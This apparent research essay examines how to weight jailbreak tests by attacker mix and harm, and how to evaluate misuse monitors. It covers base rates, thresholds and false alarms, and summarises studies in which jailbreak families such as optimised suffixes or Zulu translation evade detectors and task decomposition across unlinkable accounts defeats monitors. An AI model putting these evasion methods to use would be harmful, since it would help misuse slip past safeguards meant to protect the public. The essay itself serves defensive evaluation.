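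Guru and colleagues also disagree with Talos about skill. They gave each account a risk score that combines the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Technical skill correlated only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation. Both findings could be right, because Talos judged what people managed to build, while the score measures how worrying their use of AI was. Selection could also weaken the correlation if unskilled users get caught through carelessness and skilled ones only when they do something serious.

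Even with a complete record of attacks, test designers would have to decide what counts as one case. Anthropic describes one account that resold access to more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. This could be one case, more than a dozen, or tens of thousands, depending on whether the unit is the account, the customer, or the message. The best unit for estimating expected harm is probably one person's attempt at one goal, however many messages it takes.

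### What better data would look like

Software security has a much better basis for weights. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates, for each published software flaw, the chance that somebody will try to exploit it within the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes new estimates every day. Security companies supply records of attacks their sensors detect, and a statistical model learns which features of a flaw tend to precede an attack. A month later, FIRST can compare the forecasts with what happened.

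In one comparison, FIRST looked at about 139,000 flaws as they stood on 1 October 2023. Its data partners saw attackers try to exploit about 3,900 of them in the next 30 days. The table shows how two rules for choosing which flaws to fix would have performed.

| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of exploited flaws covered |
|---|---|---|
| Severity rating of at least 7 out of 10 | 57% | 82% |
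| EPSS estimate of at least 10% | 2.7% | 63% |

The severity rule covers more of the exploited flaws than the EPSS rule but requires about 21 times as much work. This is a strong argument for using data on what attackers do, when such data exist. The drawback is that the EPSS rule misses more than a third of the exploited flaws.

EPSS has its own selection bias, because sensors are good at detecting attacks on thousands of computers but may miss a quiet attack on one. Its estimates don't include how much damage an attack would do, so a company has to consider that separately.

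An AI company could build something similar by keeping a catalogue of known jailbreak methods, predicting which ones will appear in its logs over the next month, and checking those predictions against the logs. Several companies would have to pool their results to match the breadth of EPSS. Even then, the system would forecast only how often people try each method, but the company would still rarely learn what users did with the answers.

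### How weights can reverse a ranking

In this example with invented figures, a tester has 1,000 cases in three groups: simple false claims, public jailbreak templates and optimised search, in which a program keeps revising an attack until it works. The tester collected most of the cases from research papers, so optimised search makes up 60% of the set, although only 2% of real attackers use it.

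| Type of attack | Share of test cases | Share of attackers | System X fails | System Y fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple claims | 10% | 80% | 2% | 20% |
| Public templates | 30% | 18% | 10% | 15% |
| Optimised search | 60% | 2% | 60% | 20% |

If every test case counts equally, the attack success rates are

X: 0.10 × 2% + 0.30 × 10% + 0.60 × 60% = 39%

Y: 0.10 × 20% + 0.30 × 15% + 0.60 × 20% = 19%.

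Y looks about twice as safe. With the attackers' shares instead, the rates are

X: 0.80 × 2% + 0.18 × 10% + 0.02 × 60% = 5%

Y: 0.80 × 20% + 0.18 × 15% + 0.02 × 20% = 19%.

Now X looks about four times as safe, although neither system has changed.

Suppose next that a successful attack by optimised search does 100 times as much harm as any other successful attack, perhaps because the people who use it have more ambitious plans. If an ordinary success counts as one unit of harm, 100 attempts cause about 123 units on X and 59 on Y, so Y is again the safer system.

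The two systems do equal harm when a success by optimised search is about 19 times as harmful as any other success, so the tester only needs to judge whether the true multiplier is above or below 19.

That threshold depends heavily on the attackers' shares, which may be wrong. Suppose the 80/18/2 split covers only attackers the company caught, and the company catches 40% of those who use simple claims, 20% of those who use templates and 4% of those who use optimised search. Dividing each share by the chance of being caught gives a true split of about 59/26/15. The attackers' success rate then rises to 13% for X and stays at 19% for Y. X still does better if all successes are equally harmful, but the threshold falls from 19 to about 2.

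A real test by Cisco found a similar conflict between rankings, though its groups were different. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Cisco attacked 15 closed models from five companies, first with single messages and then with conversations. Attack success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single messages and from 7.9% to 88.3% for conversations, and the models ranked differently on the two. Someone choosing between two of these models might need to know how many attackers give up after one message.

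### What weighting does to precision

Reweighting makes some test cases count much more than others. In the invented example, each case's weight is its group's share of attackers divided by its share of the test. That is 8 for simple claims, 0.6 for templates and 0.033 for optimised search. The effective sample size is the square of the summed weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights:

1,000² / (100 × 8² + 300 × 0.6² + 600 × 0.033²) ≈ 154.

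The result depends mostly on the 100 simple claims, so the 1,000 cases give an estimate about as precise as 154 equally weighted cases would. The estimate for Y is 19%, plus or minus 6 percentage points (at 95% confidence). If the tester had collected all 1,000 cases in the proportions attackers use, the margin would have been about 2.4 points.

But a set in those proportions would include only 20 cases of optimised search. X's failure rate on them would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 21 points, which is too wide to estimate severe harm well. The margin with the original set is 4 points. If each case's weight also includes the hundredfold harm, the original set has an effective sample size of about 674. The same convenience sample can therefore be inefficient for estimating how often attacks succeed but fairly efficient for estimating harm.

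These calculations assume that the cases within each group are independent and resemble what attackers in that group would do. If the 100 simple claims are all variants of one sentence and each is weighted by 8, most of the result depends on that sentence.

### Where the harm figures come from

Harm multipliers are harder to find than attack frequencies. The risk scores that Guru and colleagues published are unsuitable as multipliers because they add up several signs of danger to help investigators decide which cases deserve attention. A score of 80 doesn't mean twice the damage of a 40. The 54 accounts that moved between computers inside a network averaged 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, so using the scores as multipliers would make this kind of intrusion count only 1.2 times as much as the average case.

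The tester should count only the harm the AI adds. OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later reports suggested the campaign went ahead without its help. If ChatGPT had written the plan, a test would have recorded a failure of the safeguards, yet the added harm might have been small.

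Getting the model to comply also doesn't guarantee that an attack will have much effect in the world. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two networks that used ChatGPT to write social media posts, most of which got little or no response. In its February report, OpenAI found that posts from the same batch could get tens of thousands of views or almost none, depending largely on how popular the posting account was. The harm estimate for such requests should therefore be an average over many campaigns, but nobody seems to have measured that average.

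Rare and severe harms may have no cases to average. A tester then has to rely on expert estimates, which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. In the example above, an error that large can change which system looks safer.

### Should tests use typical attackers or the strongest ones?

Security researchers disagree about whether to use such weights. On one side, Nasr and colleagues want defences to withstand strong attackers who adapt to them, and Arp and colleagues recommend testing against such attackers wherever possible. On this view, the current mix of attacks is a poor guide because attackers will change it.

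There is good evidence that attackers adapt. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and kept rebuilding it until the products no longer could. An attacker could use the same kind of loop against a model's safeguards.

Methods also spread from strong attackers to weaker ones. In November 2025, Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group had used AI agents to carry out most of an attack autonomously. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the same method in every class of attacker it investigated. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets now sell jailbroken models and AI hacking services.

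In the invented example, this could reverse the ranking even with no difference in harm. If attackers switched from simple claims to optimised search until its share rose from 2% to 27%, X and Y would both fail 19% of the time, and above 27% Y would be safer than X.

Others argue that worst-case tests are a poor guide to actual risk. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research asked why most internet users come to no harm in a given year, even though many have weak security. They answered that large-scale attackers have to make a profit on average, so many attacks that would work never happen. Apruzzese and colleagues make a related argument about machine learning, supported by their finding that phishers use tricks that take little effort.

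Preparing for the wrong attacker also does harm. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a security industry divided over how much to prepare for attackers' use of AI: a company that underestimates it could be an early victim, and one that overestimates it could waste millions of dollars. When AI companies misjudge attackers, legitimate users can suffer as well. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that models are in a difficult position because people who look for software flaws for a living need their help. A filter strict enough to stop every skilled attacker would probably block many of them too.

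A worst-case test can also fail to distinguish between systems. If it recorded only whether a universal jailbreak exists, every system the UK AI Security Institute has tested would get the same result, so the tester also has to report how much effort the attack took.

The evidence on what attackers do after a refusal complicates both positions. Several moved to another model instead of finding a better jailbreak. They include one of Talos's attackers and the developer of a platform for researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. The developer built a system that sent biology requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. In another of Anthropic's cases, safeguards confined a researcher studying bird flu to the company's weakest models, which gave much less help.

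These are successes for a company that wants to know whether its own model will cause harm, but the benefit to society depends on how good the alternatives are. Making one model resist optimised search does little good if the attacker can get equally good help elsewhere, but it does a lot of good if that model is well ahead of the others in the relevant field.

The case for testing against the strongest attacker is therefore most convincing where a single success could kill many people and the model offers help that is hard to get elsewhere. It is weakest for common fraud, where losses are limited, attacks are frequent enough to measure, and a company can change its defences when the attacks change. For the many harms in between, a tester can combine the two approaches.

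### Combining the two approaches

#### A score for each attacker profile

The simplest solution is to report the scores separately. X fails against 2%, 10% and 60% of attacks in the three groups, and Y fails against 20%, 15% and 20%. A bank that worries about amateurs and a government that worries about spies can then apply their own weights to the same results.

This avoids hiding a debatable choice in a single percentage. But it doesn't determine which system to release or buy, and some readers will take an unweighted average anyway. Each group also needs enough cases for a useful estimate.

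#### Minimum quotas

A quota guarantees a minimum number of rare but severe cases, and the tester then weights the results to match the attackers' mix. In the invented example, a set of 400 simple claims, 300 templates and 300 cases of optimised search would raise the effective sample size for that mix from 154 to 585. The margin of error for X's failure rate on optimised search would be about 5.5 percentage points, compared with 21 in a set of 1,000 that copies the attackers' proportions.

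Quotas work best when the tester sets them before seeing any results. Otherwise, a company could add easy cases to whichever group its model does badly on. The tester should also define "severe" by the harm an attack would cause, since a technically impressive attack may do little damage.

#### A range of weights

If nobody knows the right weights, the tester can try several plausible sets and compare the worst results. The next table covers cases in which 2% to 10% of attackers use optimised search, 18% use templates, and the rest make simple claims. In these cases, a successful attack by optimised search does 1 to 100 times as much harm as any other successful attack. The last two columns give the units of harm from 100 attempts.

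| Share using optimised search | Relative harm of their successes | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 5 | 19 |
| 2% | 10 | 15 | 23 |
| 2% | 100 | 123 | 59 |
| 10% | 1 | 9 | 19 |
| 10% | 10 | 63 | 37 |
| 10% | 100 | 603 | 217 |

Each system is safer in three of the six rows. Y's worst result is 217 units of harm, against 603 for X. Choosing Y also risks less regret, because Y does at most about 15 more units of harm than X where X is safer, while X does up to 386 more than Y where Y is safer.

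Whoever sets the range can change the outcome. If the relative harm could be at most 3, X would have the better worst-case result, 21 against 23. With a very wide range, the most extreme row always decides the outcome, and the method becomes a test against the strongest attacker. The tester should therefore give a reason for each end of the range.

#### Scheduled revision

Some weights go out of date faster than others. Guru and colleagues compared the two halves of their year of data. The most common techniques hardly changed, and the median account used 16 techniques in both halves. But the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% to 56%. Better detection may explain some of the increase. Even so, harm weights set at the start of that year could have been badly wrong by the end.

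Attack methods may be changing faster. The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers are increasingly moving from basic prompting to systems of several autonomous AI agents. If so, weights based on Talos's summer logs could already give simple claims too large a share.

A review every six months seems a reasonable minimum, with an extra one whenever a strong jailbreak becomes public or the company changes its safeguards. Safeguard changes matter because blocking simple claims gives attackers a reason to try something else.

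Each revision of the weights makes it harder to compare scores over time. If the share of attackers who use optimised search rises from 2% to 10%, attackers' success rate against X rises from about 5% to 9%, even if the model stays the same. The tester can separate this effect from changes in the model by scoring each new model with both the old and new weights. The score under the old weights can be compared with earlier models' scores, and the gap between the new model's two scores shows the effect of the change in attackers.

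## Testing monitors that watch for misuse

A monitor that flagged every user would catch every attacker, so a test made up only of attacks can't show whether a monitor is any good. The tester needs attacks to measure the detection rate, which is the share of misuse that the monitor flags, and ordinary traffic to measure the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless use that it flags. Attacker profiles help the tester choose the attacks, but the ordinary traffic has to resemble what the company's other customers do.

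### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company handles a million sessions, of which 100 are malicious. The base rate, meaning the share of all traffic that is malicious, is then 0.01%. The company's monitor catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

real alarms: 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999.

Fewer than 1% of the 10,094 alarms are real. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each, the company pays for about 1,700 hours of work to find 95 malicious sessions.

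A test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless sessions would hide this problem. With 1,000 of each, the same monitor would raise 950 real alarms and 10 false ones, so 99% of its alarms would be real. Tests with too much malware inflated the scores of malware detectors in the same way.

The test set doesn't have to copy the base rate, however. If d is the detection rate, f the false-positive rate and b the base rate, then

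share of alarms that are real = d·b / [d·b + f·(1 − b)].

A tester can measure d and f on samples of any size and then calculate the result for several values of b. Throwing away attacks until they are as rare as in real traffic only wastes data. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), which concerns a related kind of detector, found that this made the margin of error for one result about two and a half times as wide.

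The base rate is hard to estimate. A company could have a language model label a random sample of sessions. Suppose the labeller recognises 90% of malicious sessions and mislabels 0.1% of harmless ones. If 0.01% of sessions are malicious, it would label about 0.11% as malicious, 11 times the true share. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that when violations are rare, most of the error comes from the labeller's false positives. The company can correct for the labeller's error rates only if it knows them very precisely. If it thought the labeller mislabelled 0.11% of harmless sessions instead of 0.1%, its corrected base rate would be negative.

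### How much review a company can afford

The number of alarms that staff can review determines which false-positive rate matters. If the company in the example can review 500 alarms per million sessions, and up to 95 of them are real, it can tolerate about 405 false ones, a false-positive rate of about 0.04%. The tester should set the monitor's threshold to produce this rate and report how much misuse the monitor still catches. The 95% detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1% is little use to a company that would have to ignore most of the alarms.

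The right false-positive rate also depends on the volume of traffic. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector of malicious software packages with different settings for two groups of users. A rate of 0.1% meant about two false alarms a day for the people who maintain PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, while a rate of 10% meant just over one a day for a company that used only 584 packages.

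Companies can get more from a monitoring budget by having a cheap monitor pass uncertain cases to a more expensive one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tests such a system at Google DeepMind. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity, scores every prompt. A language model then checks the 8% of prompts with the least certain scores. The combination made fewer errors than either one alone, although the margins of error were wide.

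False alarms do more harm when they lead to a ban. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals against account bans in the second half of 2025 and overturned 1,700 bans. These figures don't give a false-positive rate, because some wrongly banned users never appeal and reviewers can make mistakes.

Measuring a very low false alarm rate requires a large sample of harmless traffic. At a rate of 0.04%, a sample of 1,000 sessions would produce less than one false alarm on average. The tester would need about 250,000 sessions to see 100 false alarms and estimate the rate to within about 20%. A large company has that many in its logs. Outsiders can use public collections such as WildChat, but those users may not resemble a particular company's customers.

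### What to use as ordinary traffic

Harmless requests vary widely in how suspicious they look. Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, so they tested their monitors on ordinary prompts and on innocent questions about security, such as how a well-known breach happened. The table shows how often two of the monitors wrongly flagged each kind.

| Harmless sample | Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | Probe |
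|---|---|---|
| Short coding prompts | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Coding prompts with very long attachments | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Security questions that resemble attacks | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Longer conversations about security | 19.7% | 11.5% |

Both monitors missed 8.6% of short attacks, so the better choice depends largely on the mix of harmless traffic. If 1% of a company's prompts are innocent security questions and the rest are short coding prompts, Gemini flags 0.4% of harmless traffic and the probe flags 0.8%. If security questions make up 10%, Gemini flags 1.7% and the probe flags 1.3%. The probe starts to flag less than Gemini when security questions reach about 5% of prompts. A tester should therefore draw a random sample of real traffic, add cases that resemble attacks, and report the results for each set separately.

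When they set the probe's threshold, Kramár and colleagues gave the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as much weight as the share of attacks missed. If one session in 10,000 is malicious, this weighting still treats a missed attack as about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. In the example above, one more percentage point of false positives adds 9,999 false alarms, while one more point of misses lets through a single extra attack. The right ratio depends on the harm, and a company would probably choose a much higher one for biological weapons than for spam.

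### When thresholds meet real users

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms for each real one when attacks are rare. One detector of hijacked agents had an AUROC of 0.879, but it raised 12 false alarms for every real one when the attack rate was 2%, and would raise about 250 at a rate of 0.1%.

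In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) examined this problem for jailbreak detectors. They tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals, and a simple check for improbable text, on four open chat models from 2023 and 2024. The attacks came from 12 families of published jailbreaks.

They first set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of 200 harmless prompts from a curated list of instructions. They then tested the detectors on prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. On one collection of these prompts, the false-positive rate exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model. For a detector called MTK, which compares a prompt's internal representation with those of known harmless and malicious prompts, the rate ranged from 12% to 27%. A threshold based on 200 prompts will be somewhat inaccurate, but most of the rates were higher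 than chance could explain.

Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought MTK's false-positive rate back to around 5%, but the detector then caught far fewer attacks. On Llama 2, its average detection rate across the 12 families fell from 97% to 57%. The next table shows the families that MTK most clearly missed on at least one model.

| Type of attack | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
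|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template with an optimised suffix | 11% | 0.2% | 100% | 3% |
| Translation into Zulu | 3% | 75% | 69% | 11% |
| Automatically evolved templates | 94% | 96% | 11% | 74% |
| Request broken up within a prompt | 58% | 86% | 12% | 79% |
| Average of all 12 families | 57% | 74% | 61% | 55% |

MTK had an AUROC of at least 0.85 for every family in the table, so these gaps did not show up in that measure. Small changes in the threshold could also greatly change the detection rate. On Llama 2, detection of the suffix attack rose from 11% to 100% when the false-positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%.

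At a false-alarm rate of 1%, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 42% of attacks on average, and the best result on the suffix attack was 10%. The simple check for improbable text caught every suffix attack on three of the four models, but caught no more than 17% of attacks on average across all attack families. A company would do well to combine the two kinds of detector, as long as it counts the false alarms from both.

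Updating a monitor to catch one attack can make it worse at catching others. When Tehabsim and colleagues added examples resembling the suffix attack to MTK's reference prompts, its detection of that attack on Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%. On Mistral, the same change reduced average detection of the other 11 attack families from 47% to about 10%. A company that updates its monitor after an attack should therefore repeat the whole test.

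The attackers in this study send published jailbreaks and don't adapt, so the results apply better to novices than to skilled criminals. They also concern attack prompts rather than harm. In a check by hand, only 3 of 40 answers that an automatic judge had counted as harmful would have been of real use to an attacker. At the stricter limit of 1%, a monitor would still raise nearly 10,000 false alarms per million sessions. A test with 500 harmless prompts, the number used here, gives little information about lower rates.

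### Harm spread over many requests

All these detectors judge one prompt at a time. This works if a single prompt contains the harmful request, but an attacker can split a task into parts that each look harmless and combine the answers elsewhere. The attackers whose logs Cisco Talos recovered did this. A monitor may therefore need to judge whole conversations or an account's full history, and its test cases have to be conversations or account histories to match.

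Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, built a test for this kind of attack. The attacker has a weak model that will answer anything and access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model splits up the task and combines the strong model's answers. To measure how much the strong model adds, the questions must be too hard for the weak model alone, so Brown and colleagues selected them in four steps:

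1. GPT-4.1 rewrote questions from a public test of hazardous knowledge to make them more dangerous, which produced 4,800 candidates.
2. They kept the 4,042 on which several strong models gave the same answer.
3. They kept the 1,227 that Claude models with safety training refused.
4. They kept those that weaker open models usually got wrong.

Only 50 biology questions remained, along with some on cybersecurity. Agreement between models is weaker evidence that an answer is right than an expert's judgement, but the selection worked as intended. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly. With splitting, the attacker got 51% right, compared with 19% for the best conventional jailbreak. The questions were multiple choice, so some of these correct answers were probably guesses.

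Brown and colleagues retrained a filter on such attacks. When it scored requests one by one, it reached an AUROC of 0.89 for jailbreaks and 0.76 for split tasks. They then gave monitors a memory of each user's most suspicious requests, up to 30 out of as many as 400. This raised the retrained filter's AUROC only from 0.76 to 0.79, but it raised a larger general model's from 0.71 to 0.86. Harmless requests mixed in with the harmful ones still made the alarms less reliable.

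This is good evidence that history helps, particularly if the monitor is capable enough to use it. It doesn't show how many alarms a company would face, because the harmless users in the test were also asking about hazardous subjects. They are useful as difficult cases but don't represent ordinary customers.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) examines when a monitor raises the alarm, using simulated conversations in which an AI agent carries out a split task. A monitor that read whole conversations flagged 96% of the harmful ones at a false-positive rate of 10%, which would mean 100,000 false alarms per million harmless sessions. At best, it first raised the alarm between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task in only 17% of harmful conversations, and most other alarms came too early.

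Whether an alarm is a mistake depends on what it is for, so the tester has to decide that before labelling the cases. An early alarm is a problem if the monitor cuts off a user who has done nothing wrong yet, but it may be welcome if it only leads to a closer look. The same goes for alarms on requests that the agent refuses. Most of the monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged between 28% and 48% of conversations in which the agent had refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these alarms as false positives because no harm followed, but a company that wants to find and ban attackers would count many of them as successes.

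### Requests, accounts and bans

An attacker's limits enter a monitor test as the number of requests the task needs, the number of accounts the attacker can afford, and the number of bans they can absorb. Suppose the monitor catches each harmful request with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, and the company bans the account at once. An attacker with one account who needs 50 requests escapes with probability

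0.95^50 ≈ 8%.

A monitor that looks weak in a single-request test can be quite effective against a task that takes many requests, but someone who needs only two requests escapes detection 90% of the time.

False alarms add up in the same way. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, a customer who sends 1,000 has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. The company could wait for a second alarm before it acts. Among harmless users who send 50 requests, this reduces the share affected from 4.9% to 0.12%, but it also lowers the chance of catching the attacker from 92% to 72%. Testing such a rule requires complete account histories from ordinary users, including very active ones.

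The 8% figure is correct only if misses are independent, and often they are not. Suppose half of all attackers use a disguise that the monitor never recognises, and the monitor catches 10% of the other half's requests. The average catch rate is still 5% per request, but about 50% of attackers now escape. MTK's results suggest that this is realistic, since it caught almost all attacks from some families and almost none from others. The tester should therefore run whole attacks instead of multiplying an average.

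New accounts help the attacker even if misses are independent. If the attacker keeps the answers they already have and repeats the blocked request from a new account that can't be linked to the old one, the chance of collecting all 50 answers is as follows.

| Accounts available | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 5 | 87% |
| 10 | Over 99% |

The same monitor would stop most novices who have a single account but almost no criminals who have dozens. Clymer and colleagues propose a separate test of how long it takes to replace a banned account, which shows how much time each extra attempt requires. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that organisations that repeatedly send high-risk requests to GPT-5 get a warning and usually lose access if they continue for more than seven days. A test of this rule should record how much of a task an attacker can finish in that week.

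A company can also look for patterns across accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups similar activity from different users and sends suspicious groups to a language model. With 100 harmless conversations for every attack conversation, it caught 66% of attack campaigns and wrongly refused requests in 1.5% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false-positive rate. The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, and real misuse is probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred. But six red-teamers who could see how the monitor worked tended to reuse variants of their attacks across accounts, which helped the monitor catch ordinary jailbreaks as well.

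Sun, Zhao and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026). They split 91 harmful programming tasks into individually acceptable requests and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code. A monitor was allowed to block at most 1% of the harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. They tested ten policies, including one with no defence and one with perfect knowledge of what each request would provide. None reliably stopped the attacks within those limits. On kinds of task the defences hadn't seen, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and all succeeded by the second.

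A monitor can't detect who will combine the answers, and how much this matters depends on whether harmless users also have new accounts. Sun and colleagues calculated that if harmless requests came from familiar accounts and attacks from new ones, an ideal monitor could stop all single-attempt attacks while blocking about 0.8% of the harmless requests for the same code. If harmless users also came through new accounts, it would have to block 17.5%. A test that draws its harmless requests only from long-standing customers could therefore make a monitor look far better than it would be for a service with many new users.

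Sun and colleagues let their attackers open new accounts for free, so the result applies to an attacker with a practically unlimited supply of accounts. They recommend that testers report what new accounts and retries cost. A tester could run the same attacks with one, five and fifty accounts, and report the detection rate for each at the same false-positive rate. Nobody has published figures on how often real attackers spread a task over several accounts. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) points out that estimating how common split tasks are would require private logs, so for now only the AI companies could find out.
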